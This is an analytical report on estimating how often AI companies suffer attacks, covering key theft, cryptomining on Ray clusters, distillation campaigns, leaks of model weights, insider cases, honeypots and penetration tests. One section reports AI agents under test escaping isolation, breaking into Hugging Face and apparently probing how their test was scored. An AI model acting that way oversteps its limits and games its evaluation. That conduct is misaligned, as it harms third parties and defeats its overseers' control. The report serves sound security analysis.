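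Several published figures don't measure how often attacks happen, though they may seem to. Shivam, in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, reports that gaining access to AI models made up 16% of the AI-related attack techniques that CrowdStrike, a security firm, observed in a year. That share could rise because other techniques became rarer. CrowdStrike also described a thief who sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, which is alarming but is one case. Techzine reports that the average market price of an AI account doubled in 2026. Either more buyers or a shortage of stolen accounts would push the price up, so the increase doesn't show whether thefts have become more common.

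Calculating an attack rate is also difficult because any company with a suitable cloud account can be a victim, whether or not it uses AI. In several of Mandiant's cases, the AI services in the victim's cloud account were switched off until the thieves turned them on. Dividing all known cases by the number of AI companies would therefore overstate the rate for AI companies and leave out most of the firms at risk.

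There is strong evidence that LLMjacking happens regularly, in many industries and on several continents, but there is no reliable estimate of how likely a given company is to suffer it in a given year.

### Hijacked processors

Thieves also use victims' processors directly, usually to mine cryptocurrency. The longest record of such attacks involves Ray, a program that spreads AI jobs across many machines. Ray accepts jobs without a password because its developers expect users to run it on a closed network, but many users have connected it to the internet.

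Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe two campaigns that exploited this. Their firm, Oligo Security, disclosed the first, ShadowRay, in March 2024. It had seen the attacks begin in late 2023 and reported that thousands of Ray servers had been compromised. In November 2025 it found a second campaign, run by different attackers using the name IronErn440, which may have started in September 2024. These attackers submitted a job to an exposed cluster, used Ray's own scheduling to install their software on every machine, and mined cryptocurrency.

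The newer attackers tried to avoid detection. They used no more than about 60% of a cluster's processors and hid their work on its graphics chips, so that Ray's display showed those chips as idle. Rival gangs competed for the same clusters, shutting down each other's mining programs and often the owner's work too.

The security firm Elastic described a similar deception in October 2026, in a case it called REF3364. Three machines mined cryptocurrency while their monitoring showed idle processors. An owner who relies on such monitoring may never notice the theft, so even this fairly crude crime must be more common than the reports suggest. The costs rise more slowly than in LLMjacking. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rental price of an A100, an Nvidia chip popular for AI, at $3 to $4 an hour. A thief who used eight of them around the clock would cost the owner about $580 to $770 a day.

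In its ShadowRay research, Oligo found more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. That is the number of servers outsiders can reach, including some decoys set up by researchers, and not the number of victims. Oligo confirmed that attackers had compromised some of the servers but did not say how many.

A campaign that began in April 2026 provides a better count. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) reports that researchers at Black Lotus Labs linked more than 3,400 infected servers to malware they named PoeLLM. Most of the servers appeared to run outdated versions of open-source AI software such as LiteLLM, which passes requests to models, or Ollama, which runs models on the owner's machine. The researchers think one Italian-speaking criminal was responsible. One company can own many servers, so the number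 of organisations affected is lower than 3,400, perhaps much lower.

Victim counts from separate campaigns can also overlap. The Hacker News' *TeamPCP Worm Exploits Cloud Infrastructure to Build Criminal Infrastructure* (2026) describes self-spreading malware that searched for exposed Ray servers, among other targets, in December 2025, a month after Oligo's discovery. The same badly configured cluster could be counted in both campaigns.

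Attackers also use hijacked machines for purposes other than cryptocurrency mining. Techzine reports that a hacking group linked to China runs freely downloadable AI models on other people's computers so that no AI company can monitor its prompts. An owner who found this might record it as a hijacked server and miss that the main purpose was espionage.

Many of the exposed Ray servers belonged to start-ups, research labs and users of rented cloud machines. These cases are good evidence about what happens to AI clusters that outsiders can reach from the internet, but much weaker evidence about a frontier developer's training cluster, which outsiders should not be able to reach.

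### Interrupted services

In a denial-of-service attack, an attacker sends a service so many junk requests that real users can't get through. ChatGPT suffered outages on 8 November 2023, and OpenAI said the traffic looked like such an attack. A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility. On 27 January 2025, DeepSeek restricted new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks.

DeepSeek's app had just reached the top of Apple's US download chart. A rush of new users can overload a service much as an attack can, and outsiders usually can't tell the two apart. DeepSeek had access to its own traffic records, so its statement deserves some weight, but blaming an attacker is also less embarrassing than admitting to a shortage of computers. AI services also go down for ordinary reasons. Counting every outage would give a far higher attack rate than counting only those that companies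 blamed on attacks, and neither rate would be fully accurate.

Ransomware can interrupt a service for longer. The Hacker News' *New ENCFORGE Ransomware Targets AI Model Files in Langflow RCE Attack* (2026) describes a program that locks model weights, training data and related files. It targets about 180 file types, including several that only people working with AI would have, so its makers probably meant to target them. The program cannot copy files out, so it threatens the owner's access to the weights but not their secrecy. The attacker got in through the Langflow flaw that CISA had listed as exploited more than a year earlier, in May 2025.

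The evidence for ENCFORGE is one session that Sysdig observed on one server. The same operator had attacked that server before with cruder tools, so the case counts as two attacks but only one victim. It shows that somebody has tried to hold model files to ransom, but not that criminals do it often.

Service also stops as a side effect of other crimes, and a count of denial-of-service attacks alone would miss these interruptions. The miners on Ray clusters killed their victims' jobs. In one of Google's LLMjacking cases, a reseller used up the victim's quota of AI requests. Zeabur's customers will have to find another host because of an attack apparently meant to steal keys.

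### Distillation campaigns

A developer can count the requests in a distillation campaign because they pass through its own systems, but it has more trouble finding out who sent them and why.

Anthropic's accusations in February 2026 involved three Chinese companies and 16 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reported much larger numbers. The table gives the figures that unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) took from that report.

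| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic also named SenseTime and MiniMax but didn't give the number of exchanges for either. SenseTime allegedly bought records of conversations with Claude from outside suppliers, so its own staff may not have sent Claude anything.

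The five totals add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February figure. This doesn't show that distillation increased twelvefold, because Alibaba, which the February post did not name, accounts for about four-fifths of the new total, and Anthropic may also have become better at spotting campaigns. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable it had found, so smaller campaigns are probably missing.

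The number of accounts is also a poor measure of scale. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's exchanges came from more than 3,500 accounts, which works out at around 43,000 exchanges per account. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users, or about four each, in a July campaign whose core participants OpenAI linked to Moonshot. The operators wanted the hidden reasoning that the model produces before an answer. OpenAI said that the requests had not necessarily succeeded and that it did not know whether one actor was behind them all. Techzine reports that some campaigns against Google's models exceeded 100 million prompts.

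Some of the harm falls on people outside the dispute. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed questions from users of its Kimi chatbot to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's own, relaying nearly 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Such relaying leaked sensitive information, including working log-in details for a body connected with Russia's defence ministry.

Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, have supported the companies' general account. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies date the activity to at least late 2024 and consider it likely that the Chinese government knew about it. Anthropic's September report also names five of the six, and the two documents name eight companies in total. China's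 foreign ministry called the accusations groundless, and Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

A joint advisory from three agencies would normally rank near the top of the scale of evidence, but this one contains a mistake about dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have merged evidence about several periods. The error doesn't undermine the main accusation, which the companies' own records also support, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly which models were copied and when.

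Distillation and key theft can also be parts of the same attack. OpenCode and CommandCode both described their October breaches as attempts at distillation. If they are right, the intruders wanted the keys so they could query models at someone else's expense. Adding separate totals for key thefts and distillation campaigns would then count those attacks twice.

### An intrusion by AI agents under test

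Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026 intruders broke into its systems, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that the intruders had probably been its own AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated while it tested them on hacking tasks. OpenAI moved to contain them, and in August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training.

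METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published the findings of its investigation on 26 August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

This counts as one intrusion into an AI platform, not 700, because all 700 were part of the same intrusion. It counts whether or not a person sent the intruder, since Hugging Face had to deal with an intruder in its systems either way.

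The incident doesn't belong in a count of attacks by criminals or spies, though, because nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. Including it would exaggerate how many people want to attack such companies. The chance of another accident of this kind depends on how many hacking tests developers run, how capable the models are and how well the developers isolate them. A rate per thousand tests would therefore make more sense than a rate per organisation-year, but calculating it would require developers to publish how many tests they run.

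If a person directed the "agent swarms" of October at Fireworks or Warp, the agents were tools and those breaches are ordinary attacks. The victim may be unable to tell from its own records whether a person directed the agents. In July, the company running the agents was the one that found they were part of a test.

### Counting the wave

The 14 platform breaches in October 2026 are a poor basis for estimating a yearly rate, because people noticed that month for being so bad. Suppose there are 200 such platforms (an invented number). If every month had 14 breaches, there would be 168 a year, or 84 per 100 organisation-years. If the other eleven months had none, the rate would be 7 per 100.

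The breaches may also share causes. One group may have attacked several platforms, or keys stolen from one platform may have given access to another. Publicity probably affected the count too, since companies that read about competitors' breaches have good reason to check their own logs. Fourteen victims of one campaign provide much less information about how often campaigns occur than 14 unrelated attacks would, so any rate based on these breaches is more uncertain than a sample of 14 would normally imply.

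The links also matter to customers. A company might keep copies of its keys on two platforms, each with a 7% chance of a breach in a year. If the breaches are independent, the chance that both platforms are breached in the same year is about 0.5%. If every campaign that hits one also hits the other, the chance is 7%, and the second platform would not work as a backup when the first is breached.

The October and November attacks are therefore best recorded as one wave with at least 14 known victims and an unknown number of attackers. The table gives entries for the other kinds of attack. Its rows overlap, so adding their counts would overstate the total.

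| Event type | Approximate count | Grade of evidence | Typical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of an AI developer platform | At least 14 in one wave, October to early November 2026 | Victims' own disclosures, with causes often unclear | Customers must replace their keys; one platform is closing |
| LLMjacking | Total unknown; "several" cases investigated by Mandiant in 2026 and two traced by Wiz | Security firms' technical evidence; unverified reports from users | Hundreds of dollars to about $1,000 for individuals; up to $1 million for companies |
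| Hijacked processors | Thousands of Ray servers by March 2024; over 3,400 servers in the PoeLLM campaign of 2026 | Security firms' technical evidence | Hundreds of dollars a day for eight rented A100 chips |
| Denial of service | Two prominent cases, in 2023 and 2025 | Victims' statements | Temporary outages or limits on new users |
| Ransomware built for AI files | One observed session, 2026 | One security firm's technical evidence | Unknown |
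| Distillation | Eight companies accused by Anthropic or US agencies in September 2026 | Developers' records and a government advisory; China denies the accusations | Part of the developer's lead over competitors, with no agreed value |
| Intrusion by AI agents under test | One at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Disclosure by the victim and findings by the agents' operator | Cost to the victim unknown; a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training |

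## Reported theft of model weights and sabotage of training

There are few enough public cases of companies losing control of model weights to examine each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft up to December 2025, but at least three companies' weights had spread without permission by then.

### NovelAI, LLaMA and Mistral

NovelAI sells subscriptions to AI models that write stories and draw pictures. In October 2022, days after launching its image generator, it announced that someone had broken into its code repositories and leaked proprietary software and source code. The files that circulated online included the image model's weights. Hobbyists ran the model and got pictures that matched those from the paid service, which is good evidence that the weights were genuine.

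The NovelAI case seems to count as a confirmed theft, because the company acknowledged the intrusion and strangers ended up with working copies of the weights. The safety report's statement therefore looks too strong if it covers every company's weights, but it is easier to defend if it covers only the most capable general-purpose models. NovelAI was a small company that had built its image model by further training Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download, so the thief gained only NovelAI's improvements.

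Meta's LLaMA weights spread through a breach of the terms on which Meta shared them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Nobody needed to break into Meta, because an approved recipient could pass the files on. Meta said that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and it sent legal notices to have copies taken down.

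The Mistral leak was also a breach of terms. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French AI company. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then said that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model, which Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2. The leaked copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps a developer recognise its own model. Mensch's account is the main evidence of how the model leaked, but he had little reason to invent one that embarrassed a customer.

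Developers can also expose files by mistake. Wiz reported in September 2023 that Microsoft's AI researchers had published a link to share image-recognition models, but the link gave access to their whole storage account. The account held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers. Visitors could also change or delete files, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in the models that others downloaded. Microsoft said that no customer data was exposed. This case counts as an exposure because there is no public evidence that anyone used the link maliciously.

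### The two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI holds weights that belong to its customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) dates the company's first public notice to 9 October. According to that notice, the intruders had reached environment variables for evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Fireworks had found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries.

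Fireworks published a very different account on 9 November, after the security firm Palo Alto Networks helped it investigate. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, quotes the company as writing that the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. In the same update, Fireworks disclosed the second breach, in which intruders reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider on 24 October.

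Press accounts differ on which breach involved the weights. Bloomberg reports that it was the first, and David (2026), a security engineer who read both notices, agrees in *Fireworks AI Breach*. The Russian business outlet Инк includes weights in its account of the second breach.

| Account | Breach linked to the weights | What happened to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Claims Journal | Early October | The breach "impacted" incomplete models |
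| David | Early October | The attacker "reached" incomplete weights |
| 杨 | Neither one in particular | Intruders accessed unfinished weights, though a heading describes them as leaked |
| Инк | 23–24 October | Weights were among the compromised data |
| Greig | Weights not named | Intruders accessed "datasets and other AI-related data" in the second breach, and the article opens by calling AI-specific data stolen |

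The weights were more likely taken in the first breach. Bloomberg quotes the company and keeps the two incidents apart, while Инк starts its account on 23 October and omits the earlier breach, so it could only attribute the theft of the weights to the second. Weights could also have been taken in the second breach, since a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

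The accounts indicate that intruders accessed some customers' weights, but they don't establish that anyone copied them. An intruder can see the names of files in a storage account without downloading the files. Yang's list of accessed data includes names, descriptions and creation dates as well as weights. Opening a weight file from an outside computer normally means downloading it, but a program running on the company's own machines can read the weights without sending them anywhere.

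Storage logs and records of outgoing traffic could show whether the weights were copied. Claims Journal, Greig and 杨 do not mention any record of weight files leaving Fireworks's systems. The case is therefore best described as confirmed access to customers' weights, with copying possible and perhaps likely.

The word "incomplete" probably means that training had not finished, which is how 杨 puts it, though it could also mean that the intruders reached only parts of the files. A model saved near the end of training may work almost as well as the final version, but one saved early may be useless. Many of the affected models may also have been customised versions of free ones, similar to what NovelAI lost, since David describes Fireworks as a company that sells access to open models.

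The intruders may not have wanted the weights. Fireworks linked the attack to a criminal group that makes money from LLMjacking. Such a group has an obvious use for keys but much less use for another company's partly trained model. However, thieves who copy everything within reach can still take weights by accident and sell or publish them later.

### What the first notice missed

Fireworks first reported no evidence that intruders had reached customers' models, then confirmed about a month later that they had. A count of weight incidents made in mid-October would have included none at Fireworks, consistent with the company's own notice. In the first days after a breach, "no evidence of access" often means only that the investigation is unfinished.

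Customers' accounts of the breach also changed. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* reports that Fireworks notified the workspace company Notion on 2 November of an incident that at first seemed to involve only artificial test data. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might have reached real customer records, and by 8 November Notion knew that they had obtained transcripts of users' chats with its AI.

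Those transcripts also show why the exact wording of a notice matters. According to 杨, Fireworks said it had no evidence that inference traffic, prompts or outputs had leaked, and that several of its services keep no such data by default. But Notion had used Fireworks to categorize users' queries and kept files there. A statement about one service may not cover copies of the same information stored elsewhere, whether that information is chats or model weights.

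There is better evidence of copying at Cursor. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that an attacker used a key Cursor had issued to Fireworks to copy records of coding sessions from a storage area. Some of those records contained passwords and keys, which the attacker used to reach other systems and eventually the extension store. Cursor's statement of 13 November confirms the link to Fireworks that Stamos had suggested. The stolen key was read-only, so the attacker could copy the files but not change them. Read-only access to model weights would likewise allow an attacker to copy them.

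Uber lost personal data on nearly 150,000 drivers. Fireworks found the misuse of its credentials on 6 October. According to David's timeline, somebody used compromised credentials to reach Uber's data on 7 October, and Uber cut the connection only after the provider notified it on 9 October. Uber's alerts never went off because the attacker was using valid credentials. At one gigabit per second, copying a terabyte takes a little over two hours, so an attacker could copy a large model well within a day.

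David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses. The losses could have come from separate attacks that used the same stolen credentials, or from different groups. This makes little difference to a count of weight incidents, since none of the three customers reported losing weights. The customers whose unfinished models the intruders reached have not been named, and "a limited set of accounts" could mean a few accounts or hundreds.

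### Other companies that store models

Hugging Face holds far more models than Fireworks, including private ones. In 2024 it detected unauthorised access to Spaces, the part of its site where people share applications, and suspected that intruders had obtained some users' secrets. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* suggested that the incident might have given criminals access to private models. That is plausible, because a stolen token can give an intruder access to whatever its owner is allowed to see. But Hugging Face said only that it suspected secrets had been obtained, so the incident doesn't count as access to weights.

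Shortly before, researchers at Wiz had uploaded a manipulated model to Hugging Face, run their own code when the site loaded it, and used that to gain wider access. An attacker who did the same might have reached other customers' private models. Because this was a researchers' test, it does not add to the count of attacks.

Hugging Face had a second security scare in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with its public models. Tampering would have mattered more than copying, because anyone can already download those models, while a poisoned one could spread to thousands of users.

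### Insiders

An employee may be able to steal confidential material without breaking in. In the best-documented insider case in AI, a federal jury in San Francisco in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year from May 2022, he had copied confidential Google material into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. During that time he was also developing ties with technology companies in China.

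The files Ding copied described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train and run large models. They contained no model weights, so the case is not an example of weight theft, but it shows that an insider at one of the best-defended technology companies could keep taking valuable AI secrets for months. Google discovered the copying only in late 2023, more than a year after it began.

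Ding's method would work much less well for weights. Terabytes of data would not fit in a notes application the way a few thousand pages of text do, and they would be much easier to notice leaving the network. However, an employee whose job includes moving weights between data centres may have a legitimate reason to transfer files that large. The case is therefore stronger evidence about insiders' motives, and about how slowly companies catch them, than about their chances of getting weights out.

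The best-known accusation of sabotage also involves an insider. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed a trainee that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It denied that the interference had affected its commercial products or its main large language models. It also said that online rumours, which put the damage at more than 8,000 chips and tens of millions of dollars, were seriously exaggerated. It later sued the former trainee for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million).

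ByteDance's statement is good evidence that someone disrupted a training project, since a company gains little from admitting that a trainee could do this. Its claims about who was responsible and how much damage they did deserve more caution, because ByteDance was a party to the lawsuit and had reason to reassure its customers. Even so, it sought from the trainee only roughly a tenth of the lowest amount that "tens of millions" could mean.

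The case is a rare example of sabotage that the victim noticed. Training runs often fail without any sabotage. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours, and traced most of them to faulty hardware. A saboteur who caused a few extra crashes might therefore go unnoticed. Sabotage that made the finished model slightly worse would be even harder to detect, because developers can't know exactly how good the model would otherwise have been.

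### Near misses at OpenAI

In early 2023 an intruder got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and took details of the company's AI technology from the conversations. The intruder did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its employees and board that April but made no public announcement, because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. Executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no connection to a foreign government, and they did not report the breach to the FBI. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

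The intrusion therefore stayed out of the public record for more than a year, although OpenAI knew about it, and it might never have become public if nobody had spoken to a reporter. OpenAI's reasoning had some basis, because many disclosure laws concern personal data and a conversation about research contains little of it. Model weights also contain little personal data, so a company that lost its weights but no customer data could use the same argument for not disclosing the theft, at least where no other rule required it to.

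It is hard to judge how close this breach came to a theft of model weights. The forum and the weights were on separate systems, and getting into one does not give access to the other. But employees' conversations can reveal where a company keeps its models, who has access to them and which projects are worth stealing, which would help someone plan a second attack.

Ro Khanna, a congressman from California, sought information about such undisclosed cases on 30 September 2026, when he wrote to AI companies asking about known attempts to steal their model weights. Full replies could be more informative than press reports because they would include failed attempts that no law required anyone to report, though not attempts the companies never noticed. But a single member of Congress can't force a company to answer, and each company that did would have to decide what counts as an attempt. One might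 list every phishing email sent to its engineers, while another might list only intruders who reached its storage systems.

### The count under three definitions

The number of weight thefts depends on whose weights are counted and what qualifies as theft. The broadest count below includes any case in which weights spread without the owner's permission or an intruder gained access to them. The narrowest includes only cases with good evidence that an intruder copied the weights. Neither count includes distillation.

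The wide count includes LLaMA in its bottom row because RAND considers it the leak of a leading model. The narrow count excludes it because nobody broke in to get it. NovelAI is in the narrow count for any proprietary weights, but not in the one for leading models only.

The count of zero for leading models is based on the safety report's finding, which covers only the period up to December 2025. The 2026 breaches described above include no theft of a leading model's weights, but they are not a complete record of that year. Fireworks is the only 2026 case in the table. The table counts each incident once, however many customers or models it involved.

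| Whose weights | Spread without permission, or reached by an intruder | Good evidence that an intruder copied them |
|---|---|---|
| Any company's proprietary weights | 4: NovelAI, LLaMA, Mistral, Fireworks | 1: NovelAI |
| A customer's weights held by a host | 1: Fireworks | 0 |
| A frontier developer's leading model | 1: LLaMA, if it counts as a leading model | 0 |

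## What decoy systems and security tests show

Counts of reported incidents miss attacks that nobody noticed or disclosed. Decoy systems and authorised break-ins avoid this problem because the people who run them keep records from the start. But a decoy measures only how often strangers try to get into an exposed system, and an authorised break-in shows only whether one company's defences held on one occasion.

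### How a decoy measures attempts

A honeypot is a computer set up to be attacked. It answers requests like a real service and logs who connected, when, and what they tried to do. Because it holds no sensitive data and does no real work, any visit could be a sign of an attack, as Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* explains.

The owner turns the log into a rate by discarding harmless visits, such as those from search engines, grouping the remaining requests by attacker, and dividing the number of attackers by the total time the decoys were online. Ten decoys running for 30 days provide 300 decoy-days. If 60 separate attackers appear, each decoy gets a new attacker every five days on average.

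Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes decoys that imitated LiteLLM, Langflow, Ollama and other programs that companies use to run AI models or build applications on them. Wiz saw sustained attacks over 90 days in 2026 but doesn't give the number of decoys or attackers, so nobody can calculate a rate from its findings. The three percentages it gives (90%, 81% and 63%) are the shares of cloud environments that use various kinds of AI software, not the shares that were attacked.

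The Wiz decoys are more useful as evidence of what attackers want. Some attackers installed programs that mine cryptocurrency, and one hid the program in a folder made to look like part of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Others tried to get the keys that LiteLLM holds for a company's AI models, and knew the program well enough to look for its master key in memory rather than in a file. They also asked the connected model to name itself, which would help a thief decide whether the access was worth stealing. Wiz doesn't report any theft of weights, but the decoys had no frontier model to steal.

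Other decoys have recorded larger numbers. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts across a worldwide network of AI decoys, while Symantec's decoy alone logged more than 127,000 requests. These figures are not comparable because one attacker's program can send thousands of requests. Zenity also found that attackers exploited a critical LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure, which is more useful to a company deciding how quickly to install updates.

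### One visitor, 18,747 requests

*Unleashing Chaos*, by de Oliveira and Fiser of the security firm Trend Micro, describes a decoy that imitated an ordinary software project rather than an AI company. From 1 March to 15 April 2024, its website exposed a settings file, as if by accident. Most of the secrets in the file were fake, but the cloud keys worked and gave access to storage that the researchers were monitoring.

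*Unleashing Chaos* reports 24,488 unauthorised connections in 45 days, or about 544 a day. Trend Micro's summary page for the paper gives the period as one month, which would make the daily rate about 50% higher.

About 77% of the connections (18,747) came from a single internet address. The log contains 9,340 requests to check a file's details and 9,340 to download a file, which together nearly match that address's total. One popular file-browsing program accounts for 18,992 requests. The most likely explanation is that one visitor used this program to copy the decoy's files, at two requests per file, so more than three-quarters of the "attempts" may have been a single theft.

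De Oliveira and Fiser also report growing interest in leaked settings files. Their charts compare one day in February 2023 with one day in March 2024, and the earlier decoy had a different purpose, so the comparison is weak evidence of a trend.

### Why attempts don't convert into breaches

The Trend Micro figure is a poor basis for estimating breaches at AI companies. At the same pace, the decoy would receive about 199,000 connections a year. If each company received as many and one in 10,000 succeeded (an invented rate), each would suffer about 20 breaches a year. Counting all connections from the busiest address as one attempt would cut that estimate by about three-quarters, to just under five, which is still far too high.

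Whether an attack works depends mostly on the target, so the main mistake is to treat each request as a separate chance of success. Even 20,000 requests for a key file will fail if the company hasn't leaked one, but the first competent thief to find a working leaked key will get in.

A better calculation multiplies how often a company exposes something valuable by the chance that an attacker finds it before the company fixes it. If a company leaks a working key once every five years, and a thief finds it in time 80% of the time, the company suffers an average of 0.16 such breaches a year. The number of requests thieves send, whether 100 or 20,000, doesn't change this estimate.

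Decoys are good evidence of how quickly attackers look for leaked keys. De Oliveira and Fiser saw strangers request settings files within hours of the decoys going online, so if a company takes a week to notice a leak, an attacker will probably find it first. But decoys can't show how often real companies leak keys, because the researchers leaked these ones on purpose.

Wiz advises owners to assume that any AI service open to the internet without a password has already been compromised. This is sensible for owners, but an analyst who made the same assumption would count all 230,000 exposed Ray servers that Oligo found as compromised, even though exposure alone doesn't prove that.

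Decoys also attract mainly attackers who scan the whole internet for open servers. An intelligence service that wants one company's model has no reason to visit them, so frequent attacks on a decoy are much better evidence about LLMjacking and cryptocurrency mining than about the theft of frontier weights.

### Old flaws at AI cloud companies

Tests of real companies can show how common weaknesses are. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) describe tests that their firm, SemiAnalysis, ran between April and July 2026 on 32 clusters at 25 "neoclouds", companies that rent out chips for AI work.

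The providers supplied the clusters for SemiAnalysis to rate, so the sample leaves out any provider that didn't take part, and those that did had good reason to show their best machines. The testers worked from an ordinary customer's account and relied on publicly known flaws, some more than three years old, so a serious attacker could have done more.

Even so, the barriers between customers failed at some providers. At one, the key used by a monitoring dashboard gave access to the logs of every customer, including banks and a national intelligence agency. At another, the testers could list 532 machine names and other endpoints on a shared network. In the worst case, a combination of mistakes let the testers run code in another customer's workspace. They demonstrated this on a second account of their own. A prominent inference service used the same shared system.

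Nanos and colleagues don't say how many of the 25 providers failed. At least one of them, or 4%, had the worst weakness when tested, but that share isn't the yearly chance that an attacker will exploit it. A provider's results can also depend on which cluster the testers get, since Microsoft's Azure produced very different results in two environments.

The testers told every provider what they had found, and the providers either confirmed in writing that they had fixed the problems or let the testers check the fixes. A second test of the same clusters in September would therefore probably have found fewer of these flaws, but providers outside the sample may still have had them.

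The findings apply best to start-ups and inference services that share machines. Frontier developers usually rent whole machines and limit what the provider's staff can do on them, but some risk remains. On at least one host, the customer could reach the small computer inside the network card, where changes can survive after the provider wipes the machine for its next customer.

### The break-in at Anthropic

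In October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral told Anthropic that it had got into the company's internal systems. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers tried for a few days without success, then used AI agents, which got in within 12 hours through flaws in other firms' business software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Some of those messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models.

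Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said it had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. Anthropic said its monitoring had picked up some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day, Инк reports. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

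UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* calls the test authorised because it took place under a programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws. But Anthropic says that Cathedral broke the rules by not disclosing everything it had done, and exaggerated the danger to national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum.

Cathedral and Anthropic both have something to gain. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) notes that Cathedral sells AI-based security services to the US government, so a frightening report is good advertising. Anthropic was preparing to go public and had reason to play the problem down. The most useful outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos of Cognition, who reviewed the findings for the Washington Post and thought that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

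Infobae also describes a similar case from July, in which three researchers at Hacktron AI got into OpenAI in under 72 hours and reached its internal code repository. They spent less than $3,000 on AI services, and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward.

Infobae gives the companies too much credit in concluding that the strong security around the models held in these cases, because there is no sign that either team tried to reach the weights. Testers who follow the rules stop once they have proved that a flaw exists. Cathedral's test shows that Anthropic's office systems were open to attack, but it did not test the protection of Anthropic's models.

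Neither case gives a success rate, because failed tests rarely make the news. Two successes would be alarming if there were only two attempts, but fairly reassuring if there were 500. Cathedral and Hacktron also chose their own targets and routes, as real attackers do, so their results don't show how secure an average AI company is.

The low cost matters more for estimating how likely attacks are. If three people can reach a frontier developer's code for a few thousand dollars, a shortage of money or skill probably doesn't explain why so few such break-ins are known. Either few people are trying, or some succeed without telling anyone.

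### Keys left in public code

Some attackers don't need to find a flaw, because programmers accidentally publish passwords and keys. Wiz searched for such secrets on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and found leaks at 65% of the companies in the Forbes AI 50, a yearly list of promising private AI companies. Forbes chose the companies, so Wiz could not pick easy targets, but the list leaves out very large companies such as Google and thousands of smaller ones.

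The figure is the share of companies with at least one leak that Wiz could find. It isn't a yearly rate, because a key can sit in old code for years. It also doesn't show what the keys opened, which could range from a test account to a store of private models.

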